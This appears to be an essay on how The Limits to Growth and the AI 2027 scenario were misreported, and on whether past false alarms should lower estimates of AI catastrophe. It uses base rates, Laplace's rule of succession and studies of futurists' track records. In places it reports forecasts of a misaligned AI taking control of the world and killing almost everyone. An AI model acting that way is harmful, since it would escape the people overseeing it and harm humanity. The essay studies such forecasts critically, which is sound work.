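Meadows and colleagues list three conclusions in the introduction to *The Limits to Growth*. The first, the only one with a deadline, is that if present growth trends continue unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry will then most probably go into a "sudden and uncontrollable decline". The second is that people can change those trends and reach a stable state that meets everyone's basic needs. The third is that the sooner they start, the better their chances.

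But the book also contains much nearer dates, some taken from other people. The introduction opens with a 1969 statement by U Thant, then UN secretary-general, that the world had "perhaps ten years left" to start cooperating on population, the environment and the arms race before such problems grew beyond control. The pages on resources open with a US government council's warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century.

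Then comes the table of reserves, which gives three lifetimes for each material. Here are five of its nineteen entries, in years from about 1970:

| Material | Known reserves, constant use | Known reserves, growing use | Five times the reserves, growing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Tungsten | 40 | 28 | 72 |

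A reader skimming the book for dates would have found many before 2000, but none was for the collapse of society.

### From a book review to a UN report

Turner, who compared the scenarios with data in 2008, also collected false accounts of the book. His earliest example is a 1972 New York Times review by Peter Passell and two other economists. They attributed to the book a claim that world reserves of silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials would run out within 40 years.

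Turner objects that the book clearly credits this to the US Bureau of Mines. The reserves and growth rates did come from the Bureau, but the table's notes show that Meadows and colleagues calculated the lifetimes under growing use themselves, with their formula for reserve life. The reviewers' figure also fits both columns for known reserves. It is wrong only if reserves turn out to be five times larger, in which case all three materials last more than 40 years.

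The reviewers made a clearer mistake when they wrote that all the model's simulations "invariably end in collapse", because the stabilized world runs do not. They could have accurately written that every run in the book that let industry keep growing ended in decline, which would have been nearly as damaging.

Later critics, including the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg in 2001, quoted how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. They left out the next column, which allows for discoveries by assuming five times the known reserves. Patrick Michaels had been similarly selective when he showed Congress only Hansen's scenario A. Neither column was a forecast. Quoting both would have been fairer, but the longer lifetimes would soon have looked wrong too. Counting from 1970, they have now passed for eight of the nineteen materials, including oil, copper and silver, and companies still produce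 all eight.

Turner found the story of a failed prediction in a talk at Britain's Royal Society of Arts, in teaching material for children and in a text for university economics students. By 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme had repeated it, reporting in its *Global Environment Outlook* that *The Limits to Growth* had forecast world collapse by 2000. A 2001 book on sustainable development claimed that models like World3 had suggested humans and most other life would cease to exist within 250 years, "by about 2195". World3 stops in 2100, with billions of people still alive in the standard run. The dates are also inconsistent, since 250 years before 2195 is 1945, before World3 existed.

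Turner defends the book, and he lists examples of the error without estimating how many writers described the book correctly. His list therefore shows how far the error spread, but not how common it was. He suggests that false accounts may partly explain why governments never adopted the book's recommendations. That seems doubtful, since governments had stronger reasons than a misquoted table to avoid restraining economic growth.

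### Donella Meadows looks for the source

Donella Meadows collected other examples in a 1995 newspaper column, which her institute's website reposted as Meadows (2012). Three came from 1992, the year of the sequel, *Beyond the Limits*: a New York Times article by Stephen Pyne, a Reuter report and a Cato Institute text. The fourth came from *A Moment on the Earth*, a new book by the journalist Gregg Easterbrook. Pyne wrote only that the original book had predicted something much worse than what happened, which is too vague to check. The table compares the other three examples and the UN report with the closest match in the original book.

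| Later version | Nearest thing in the 1972 book |
|---|---|
| Cato, 1992: society would perish by the 1980s if business as usual continued | A decline within a hundred years if growth continued. U Thant's ten years were for starting to cooperate. |
| Reuter, 1992: oil and commodity prices would soar, and China and India would starve | Most important resources "extremely costly" in a hundred years. Meadows denies that any scenario had China and India starving by the 1990s. |
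| Easterbrook, 1995: oil would run out by the 1990s | Known oil reserves would last 20 years with growing use, and five times as much would last 50. |
| UN Environment Programme, 2002: the world would collapse by 2000 | The same hundred-year conclusion |

Cato's version is the most instructive because it kept the condition but changed the date. The world did broadly carry on with business as usual, so anyone who trusted Cato would conclude that the condition had been met and the forecast had failed, even though the correct date has not yet arrived.

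The Reuter report may have mixed up two sets of warnings. The Paddocks forecast mass starvation in India, and Ehrlich, who praised them, also has a comment on the back cover of *The Limits to Growth*. The report's point about prices is fairer. Meadows and colleagues had cited rising mercury and lead prices as a sign that scarcity was beginning, but by 1992 the real prices of many metals had fallen.

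Meadows thought that people repeated the error because they wanted it to be true, and noted as evidence that nobody ever accused the book's optimistic scenarios of being too cheerful. Wishful thinking probably explains some of the cases, but the UN Environment Programme had no obvious wish to discredit an environmental warning. The optimistic scenarios also escaped criticism for a simpler reason: they depended on sweeping policies that no government adopted, so events could not prove them wrong.

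Easterbrook himself gave a more mechanical explanation. Meadows had met him at a conference a few years earlier and asked how she could stop the story. He told her that journalists looked up earlier coverage in a computer database, so each repetition added another entry for the next reporter to find. He said all she could do was wait for someone to repeat it, write a correction and get that into the database too. He later repeated the story himself. His account explains how a mistake can spread among people with no motive to make it, if they check it against each other's coverage instead of the book.

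Meadows overstated her case in one place, writing that the book does not "even hint" anywhere that modern society might perish by the 1980s. The first page of the introduction includes U Thant's warning that the world's problems might be beyond control within a decade, which is at least a hint of something close to that.

### Did the authors invite the misreading?

Critics can reply that the reputation of *The Limits to Growth* is partly its authors' fault. The book called its graphs predictions only in a very limited sense, but an explanation of how feedback loops behave would not have sold millions of copies. The alarming model runs made the book famous, and its promoters emphasised them.

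The book contains good evidence for this view. In a commentary at the end, the Club of Rome's executive committee wrote that people would make the effort required only if they were convinced there was "no other avenue to survival". The committee wanted scientists, politicians and the public to accept the book's "sense of extreme urgency", and it planned further research and a world forum, though it also said it would be happy to find its assessment too gloomy. On the back cover, Robert Townsend, a former head of the car rental firm Avis, says that "the earth is kaput" if the book doesn't blow readers' minds.

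*The Limits to Growth* also made its condition, that growth continues, sound more settled than it was. Right before its three conclusions, it said that the vast majority of policymakers seemed to be pursuing goals inconsistent with them. A reader who believed this would expect growth to continue, and would therefore take "if growth continues, collapse is the most probable result" as a forecast of collapse. Early reviewers also had little besides this popular book to go on, because the full technical report didn't come out until 1974.

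The publisher's own summary is more careful than this reputation suggests. The back cover calls the message "urgent and sobering", but it says the Earth "probably cannot support" present rates of growth much beyond 2100, "if that long". That claim is hedged and applies only to present rates of growth, and the cover also mentions a "message of hope" about a stable society.

The critics' reply therefore explains well why some readers believed the authors expected a collapse, and those readers had not badly misread them. It doesn't explain why anyone thought the collapse was due by the 1980s or 2000. However loudly the authors campaigned, they were warning about the next hundred years, and the people who supplied the earlier dates are responsible for them because they could not have drawn them from the authors' conclusions.

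### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has a year in its title. When the team began drafting it in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The team uses AGI to mean, roughly, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task. In February 2025, two months before publication, his median moved to 2028. The team kept 2027, which was still his most likely year, and explained this in the first footnote.

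The mode and the median differ because nobody can rule out a long wait. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with the remaining 43 percent for later or never. The mode is 2027, the single most likely year, although the forecaster sees an 82 percent chance that AGI will arrive in some other year or not at all. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. If a newspaper reports the mode and later reports the median, its readers will think the forecaster has added three years, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

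Several critics thought the presentation misleading long before any newspaper made that comparison. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code behind the timeline forecast and found serious faults. Titotal also pointed out that none of the authors had 2027 as their median, and suggested that the work spread widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, not science. In November 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that if you name something "AI 2027" and a few months later think the date is 2030, what you wrote was misleading or wrong.

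The charge of "misleading" is fair, at least about the title, but "wrong" doesn't follow. Even with a median of 2030, 2027 could have been a reasonable choice of most likely year, and 2027 had not yet begun. Marcus describes the story's form accurately, but the story also contains numbers that people can check, and the authors have since graded some of them.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made good points, which led the team to adjust its model, but he found the critique too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He agreed that the scenario's name had contributed to people fixating on the timing, which he said happened more than the team had expected. In a 2025 online reply to another critic, he conceded that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at the launch or taken the time to move the story later. That critic worried that if nothing dramatic had happened by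 2028, the public would put AI safety in the same category as the 2012 apocalypse, a concern Lifland called very reasonable.

He argues that the title also did some good. Many readers came away thinking that powerful AI could arrive soon, which was roughly what the team wanted to convey. The scenario got more attention than he had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his guesses. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. A title without a year might have misled fewer people simply because fewer would have read the scenario.

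### The doomsday that newspapers delayed

On 22 November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note about the later medians to the front page of *AI 2027*, "to prevent misunderstandings". Even so, after the team released a new forecasting model at the end of December, the press misreported it in early January as a delay to the end of the world. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" as rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

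Later that month the AI Futures Project published a correction naming articles in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post. It describes three errors:

- **False confidence:** The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror implied that the team had been confident of reaching an AI milestone in 2027.
- **Mode against median:** Every outlet except Inc compared the old most likely year with the new model's output when all its uncertain inputs sit at their medians. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
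- **The wrong forecaster:** The same four outlets took the dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's. By default the site used the settings of Lifland, who expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

This is the authors' own account of their critics' mistakes, but Inc's headline, which begins "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", supports the first point. In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he thought a misaligned AI that took over was less than 50 percent likely to kill all humans, and that many of the authors had been close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. The headline left out the other ending and this uncertainty, and dated the deaths three years earlier than the scenario did.

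Together, these errors made a modest change look like a large one. TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", with superintelligence in 2034. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on a small AI news site as late as October 2026, applied the 2034 date to AGI instead, writing that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034.

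| Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Median, according to Voss | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers had the direction right. Kokotajlo had written in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated measurable progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. But a delay of about two years in an uncertain forecast is not very newsworthy, and Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

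The team made some of these mistakes easy to make. It admits that it did not report its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, so a reporter would have had to search for two comparable numbers. The website stated beside the graphs whose settings it was using, but Kokotajlo was the famous member of the team, which has since made his settings the default.

The delay did not last. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* again shortened the team's timelines slightly. By the time Voss reported the postponement to 2034, the team had spent most of the year shortening its timelines. Reporters now use a search engine instead of Easterbrook's database, but one who relies on earlier articles can still repeat an old mistake after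 its correction.

### Who lost what

| Where the loss occurred | *The Limits to Growth* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Printed near dates for reserves, and quoted U Thant's ten years. Presented the condition as likely to hold. | Put the most likely year in the title and the later median in a footnote. Made comparable numbers hard to find. |
| Publishers, sponsors and press | The Club of Rome campaigned on urgency. Reporters copied one another. | Newspapers compared different statistics, mixed up two forecasters and put extinction in the headlines. |
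| Opponents | Reviewers denied that any run avoided collapse. Later critics quoted one column of the table, and Cato supplied a false date. | Krishnan treated the title as the whole forecast. |

*AI 2027* deserves more of the blame than *The Limits to Growth*. The worst claims about the 1972 book, such as that it predicted collapse by 2000, contradict its stated conclusions, and no reasonable amount of extra care would have prevented them. The confusion over *AI 2027* began with the year in its title, which the team chose knowing that the lead author's median had already moved past it. They could easily have changed the title and kept the story as it was.

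Opponents did much more of the damage to the reputation of *The Limits to Growth*. Krishnan at least criticized something the authors had done, and most of the errors in January 2026 seem to have come from haste. Confusing a mode with a median gives a newspaper a better headline but no political advantage.

The two works were also misremembered in different ways. People forgot the date in *The Limits to Growth* and often its condition. With *AI 2027*, they mainly missed the uncertainty, taking one likely year for a confident prediction. Its forecast was less clearly conditional to begin with, because the authors had not yet settled whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

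### "2027 After All"

In November 2026 the team changed its forecast again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the speedup. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

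This time a parenthesis states the condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the full title of the post continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", without it. An intelligence explosion is also a larger claim than the arrival of an AI researcher, because it means that AI goes on to improve itself very rapidly. The authors had published a long correction about lost qualifications in January, but their headline ten months later omitted the main one.

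Some readers preserved the condition. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, included it, wrote "may" in its headline, and warned that METR's figure for AI's contribution was a guess. The blogger Alex Wennerberg also kept a version of the condition, "on our current path", but his *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) objects that the post, and a researcher's comment on it, obscure the danger with "dry qualifiers". He prefers the clarity of protesters whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". He has a point that some readers will miss the warning if the authors keep every qualification, but without the qualifications others will remember it as a prophecy.

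Sympathetic readers can drop a forecast's qualifications as easily as hostile ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Lifland and colleagues are themselves more cautious than that, giving a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

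*AI 2040*, the group's other recent scenario, could add to the confusion. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Axios covered it in July 2026. Because the year in *AI 2027* was the group's guess, someone who knows only the two titles could easily mistake the 2040 goal for a new forecast and conclude that the group has postponed its old one by thirteen years.

Lifland and colleagues also call for companies to pause or slow their most advanced AI work, and for an international agreement to follow. If that happens early in 2027, the forecast's condition will not be met and the forecast will be void. They will have got what they called for, but anyone who remembers only the title of their post will count it as a second failed prediction for the same year.

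## Whether past false alarms make AI catastrophe less likely

People now cite old warnings, accurately remembered or not, as evidence against new ones. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed his warning above Greta Thunberg's on climate and Paul Ehrlich's on famine. The editorial board wrote that it would be concerned if it hadn't already heard "countless predictions" of this kind.

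### The argument from failed prophecy

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same argument in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, "has sparked a moral panic", and he compared people who fear AI to a millenarian cult. He conceded that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He mainly argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and he used the history of panics to explain why so many people believe the warnings anyway.

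The political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives better examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, because several of the forecasters he cites were eminent and writing about their own subject. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War ended about a decade later with almost no violence.

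In the strongest version of the argument, past forecasters of catastrophe were sincere, well informed and hard to refute. Few readers in 1968 could have found the flaw in Ehrlich's case. If persuasive arguments for catastrophe have usually turned out wrong, for reasons that became clear only later, a persuasive argument about AI probably has a hidden flaw too, and readers should start from a low probability even if they can't find the flaw. A plausible reason for this pattern is that forecasters can describe a threat in detail but can't foresee all the adjustments that millions of people will make to it.

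Mueller adds that societies can restrain a dangerous technology once they decide to, as he thinks they did with nuclear weapons. This is probably the most useful point a sceptic can take from the past cases, because it concerns how societies respond to danger and not just how reliable forecasters are. Families did have fewer children, and governments did cut CFCs. But this mainly lowers the chance that AI will go unrestrained. It does little to show that unrestrained AI would be safe, and somebody has to be worried before a society decides to act.

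The editorial's examples are weaker than they look because, of the three past forecasts it quotes, only Ehrlich's clearly failed. He predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the 1970s. Thunberg's forecast set a five-year deadline to stop using fossil fuels but gave no date for the extinction. President Carter said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s if oil use kept rising by 5 percent a year, which it did not.

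Some coverage of Coxon's warning also left out its condition. According to a television summary quoted by The Daily Wire, he said that self-improving AI might be able to seize control of the world within this decade unless its development slows. The editorial omits the condition, at least where it quotes him, and so does the headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

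### Which past cases to count

A sceptic needs a reference class to turn a list of failed forecasts into a probability. This is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, and the choice of set largely determines the probability.

Every forecast that humanity would be extinct by a date now past has been wrong. The writer Andrew Doyle cites Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that there would be "no humans on Earth by 2026". Doyle thinks such claims make people quick to dismiss warnings about AI.

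Famine forecasts have a mixed record. Ehrlich's was badly wrong, but from late 2010 an American-funded early warning network reported that drought was pushing Somalia towards a food crisis, and the famine that followed killed about 260,000 people. If the reference class includes every expert warning of serious harm, many were correct, such as those about tobacco, leaded petrol and CFCs.

The same event can count as a false alarm or as a correct forecast. Mueller's list of false alarms includes a British prime minister's warning, between the wars, that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists the Second World War among prophecies of mass death that came true. European civilization survived, but the war killed at least 60 million people. Since "AI catastrophe" can mean extinction or mass death, past cases should meet the same standard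 as the AI forecast under discussion. Anyone who would count 60 million deaths from AI as a catastrophe has to count the Second World War as a catastrophe that was correctly predicted.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several reference classes and ways of combining them. His starting probabilities for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that the reference classes give some reason for concern even without speculation about how AI will work, but that most of them don't support a probability of doom above 50 percent. His estimates from the same classes for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control were much higher, between 5 and 60 percent.

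Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no reference class is suitable for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. They argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the usual candidates, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a very large one occurs, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers.

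Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI is unlike anything before it, governments shouldn't base policy on numerical estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. But the same reasoning weakens the argument from failed prophecy just as much. If AI has no precedent, Ehrlich's mistake about wheat can't show that AI is safe. A sceptic therefore can't consistently claim both that AI is like past false alarms and that it has no precedent.

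They do acknowledge that uniqueness is a matter of degree, which leaves some room for a rough base rate. A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate the probability, because if it does nothing, it is acting as though the probability were low.

### Hits that are missing from the record

If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Suppose experts had issued twenty separate extinction warnings. If each had a 1 percent chance of coming true, humanity would survive all twenty about 82 percent of the time. If each had a 20 percent chance, it would survive only about 1 percent of the time. In either case, any surviving historian would find that none of the warnings had come true.

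People disagree about whether the historian's own survival is evidence. Some say it isn't, because any historian who is counting must have survived. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that it is. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if they had killed him. If that reasoning is right, surviving twenty warnings favours the 1 percent figure over the 20 percent figure by a factor of about 70.

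This problem applies to extinction and, to a lesser degree, to disasters that would leave few people to record them. That is a narrower range than people who worry about AI sometimes suggest. Famines, oil shortages and computer failures leave plenty of survivors, so the problem can't excuse the failed forecasts of Ehrlich or of those who predicted general collapse in 2000.

The record also leaves out successful forecasts, because people who collect failed prophecies have no reason to include them. In 1887 Friedrich Engels forecast a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would kill each other, and about that many died in the First World War. In September 2019, months before Covid-19 appeared, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill tens of millions.

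*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites leaded petrol and the Chornobyl reactor as dangers that people played down. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) counters with Malthus, the year 2000 bug, and a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky's failed prediction is much better evidence against him than anything Ehrlich got wrong, because the same person is making the same kind of claim. It is a reason to discount his confidence, but as the reviewer notes, someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

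Sceptics can also point to a bias in the opposite direction, because people forget most false alarms too, especially minor ones. Nobody has a complete list of expert warnings from which to calculate a hit rate, so nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Twenty false alarms and no hit

Suppose someone did have such a list, with twenty false alarms and no hit. A standard formula for the chance that the next alarm is real is the rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s hits in n cases, it gives

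(s + 1) / (n + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

The rule assumes that every alarm has the same unknown chance p of coming true, that the alarms are independent, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. After twenty misses, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)²⁰, and the average of p under those weights is 1/22.

None of these assumptions fits well. Ehrlich and the Paddocks forecast the same famine, so their failures are hardly independent. The starting assumption favors people who forecast catastrophe, because with no record the rule gives the first forecaster a 50 percent chance of being right. The table shows how much the estimate depends on such assumptions.

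| Record | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Twenty false alarms | 4.5% |
| Twenty false alarms and one hit | 8.7% |
| Ten false alarms, after removing ten forecasts as void | 8.3% |
| A hundred false alarms | 1.0% |
| Twenty false alarms, starting from an expected hit rate of 1 in 100 with the weight of ten cases | 0.3% |

A sceptic could defend any of the lower figures, but all of them are above zero. Even a 1 percent chance of mass death would be far above what governments accept from a dam or a nuclear power station.

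The calculation also treats all alarms alike, whether the forecaster claimed certainty or a 10 percent chance. If twenty forecasters each correctly say 10 percent, there is a 12 percent chance that none of the disasters happens. If they each correctly say 90 percent, the chance is practically zero. Twenty failures are therefore strong evidence against forecasters who spoke with certainty, as Morgenthau did, but only weak evidence against those who said 10 percent. Mueller complains that AI forecasters who say 10 percent are "more cagey" and will be able to boast in ten years that they were 90 percent right. They would be wrong to boast, since one quiet decade is almost no evidence for their figure. But Morgenthau's example should have taught forecasters to give probabilities short of certainty, as they do.

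### How much a warning should change the estimate

The rule of succession estimates the chance that an alarm is true from how often past alarms came true. Another method starts with the probability of danger based on other evidence, then adjusts it for the warning. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 20, or 2 percent, are catastrophically dangerous. Experts warn about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the safe ones, so a warning is three times as likely when the danger is real. They issue 18 correct warnings and 294 false ones. Of the 312 technologies they warn about, 18 are dangerous, so a warning nearly triples the probability of danger, from 2 percent to 5.8 percent.

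In this example, 94 percent of warnings are false alarms, and there is a 30 percent chance that twenty in a row would all be false. When disasters are rare, people should therefore expect long runs of false alarms even from experts who know something, so such a run doesn't show that their warnings are worthless.

Both inputs are invented. The 2 percent has to come from evidence other than the warning, and a sceptic might start much lower, because people have introduced thousands of technologies and none has yet wiped them out. The factor of three assumes that experts can tell danger from safety to some extent, and it applies only once for each independent judgement. A second expert who reached the same view independently would raise the estimate to about 16 percent, but one who was persuaded by the first would add almost nothing.

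False alarms are evidence about that factor. If experts warn about safe technologies as often as about dangerous ones, the factor is 1 and the estimate stays at 2 percent. The estimate would fall below 2 percent only if experts warned about safe technologies more often than about dangerous ones, which hardly anyone claims. A poor record among forecasters is therefore a reason to ignore them and look at the other evidence, but not a reason for lowering the original estimate.

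### Alexander's reply and what sceptics can keep

In 2024 Alexander replied to arguments of this form on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after seeing one that compared fear of AI to old fears about coffee. He parodied it by arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

He then looked for a better argument behind it. The coffee story might show that experts can be wrong, but this refutes only people who are 100 percent certain. It might instead remind readers of a general tendency to panic, but then someone would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, of which he gave leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda as examples. Or each example might be a small piece of evidence. He answered that an example somebody went looking for is almost no evidence, because everyone already knew that at least one past worry had been mistaken.

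Alexander admits that people on his own side also argue from single historical examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That example is no better as evidence about superintelligence than the old warnings about coffee. Alexander also notes that the coffee warnings were correct, since kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and they did.

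Alexander's reply works against a single anecdote. It is less effective against Mueller, who offers several cases from one field, or against anyone willing to do an unbiased survey. Alexander thinks even a fair sample would matter little, because there is so much more direct evidence about whether a thing is dangerous. That is true of coffee, but people disagree about what the direct evidence on AI shows. A base rate is most useful when there is such disagreement, if a suitable one exists.

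Whatever they make of the base rate, sceptics can still point out that incentives favour raising the alarm. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, so that competition for attention feeds a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings". Forecasters who are wrong also seldom suffer for it, as Ehrlich's honours show.

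Experts also select themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that forecasters who take an interest in AI risk tend to come from communities already worried about it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

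Both points reduce the factor in the second calculation. If experts would warn about 60 percent of safe technologies instead of 30 percent, a warning raises the probability of catastrophe from 2 percent to only about 3 percent. But selection is hard to measure, and it affects every field. People who study volcanoes also tend to think volcanoes matter, and few people treat that as a reason to ignore these researchers. Financial motives don't settle the matter either. Andreessen argues that AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", but his own firm invests in AI companies.

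Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) rightly distinguishes why a fear is popular from whether it is justified. People have expected many technological apocalypses, and the ideas have spread in similar ways, which suggests a common social pattern. That pattern may explain a fear's popularity, but readers still have to judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

### How well long-range forecasters have done

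Past forecasts about AI are a closer comparison than forecasts of famine. Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would transform science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32 percent within 50, so more than half predicted it too early.

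Muehlhauser also found that later accounts exaggerate how much hype there was about early AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". After about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so the field seems to have learned from its mistakes. This record is a reason to be wary of forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon, but it is not evidence about whether AI would be dangerous once it arrived.

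*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) looks at predictions about technology in general. It reports on a study that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb Research, a small consultancy. Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions, and graded those that looked at least thirty years ahead. Arb's accuracy percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

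| Share correct | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Karnofsky calls this "fine" for writers who were mostly guessing, and thinks that people who spend years on AI forecasts should do better. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, so he had an interest in the answer. He also acknowledges that there is no benchmark. How impressive it is to get half right depends on how surprising the predictions were, and the graders had to judge that themselves. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb had to assign one.

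Professional futurists had similar scores in some studies. In one, whose method Open Philanthropy describes, a panel of eight experts graded the 100 technology forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* and judged about 45 percent accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 percent confident, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still say useful things about the future. Both may be right, but readers who take a forecaster's stated probability at face value can be badly misled.

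Futurists score much lower under stricter grading. If a prediction counts only when it comes true as worded, no well-known futurist whose predictions are specific enough to check scores above about 10 percent. Ray Kurzweil scores 7 percent, though his admirers credit him with 86 percent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scores 3 percent. Earlier graders found about as many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true as false, but his predictions for 2019 did much worse. The scores differ partly because graders chose different predictions and partly because they gave different amounts of credit for near misses, so no single percentage describes how well futurists do.

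The futurists with the worst scores tended to extend one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. Forecasters who knew a field in depth did better. Microsoft's leaders, for example, did well in their mid-1990s memos about the internet, although people remember those memos partly because they were right. This is some evidence against Ball's view that insiders are less reliable, at least when they predict what the technology will do.

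Predicting what the technology will do is also only part of forecasting a catastrophe. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on a wide reading of old predictions, concludes that futurists were fairly good at predicting what would become feasible, though often too early, and poor at predicting the long-term effects on society. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an AI investor, shows a similar difference in its one-year forecasts. By its own grading, its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 scored 75 percent on products, adoption and company behaviour, but 38 percent on geopolitics.

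A forecast of AI catastrophe is right only if companies build very powerful AI, it turns against people or someone misuses it, and nobody stops it in time. If each of these had a 45 percent chance and they were independent, all three would happen about 9 percent of the time. The last two depend on behaviour and social response, which forecasters have predicted worst. Andreessen's assurance that AI "will not destroy the world" is also a long-range forecast about behaviour and social response, and he gives no probability for it.

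## How to score a conditional forecast of AI catastrophe

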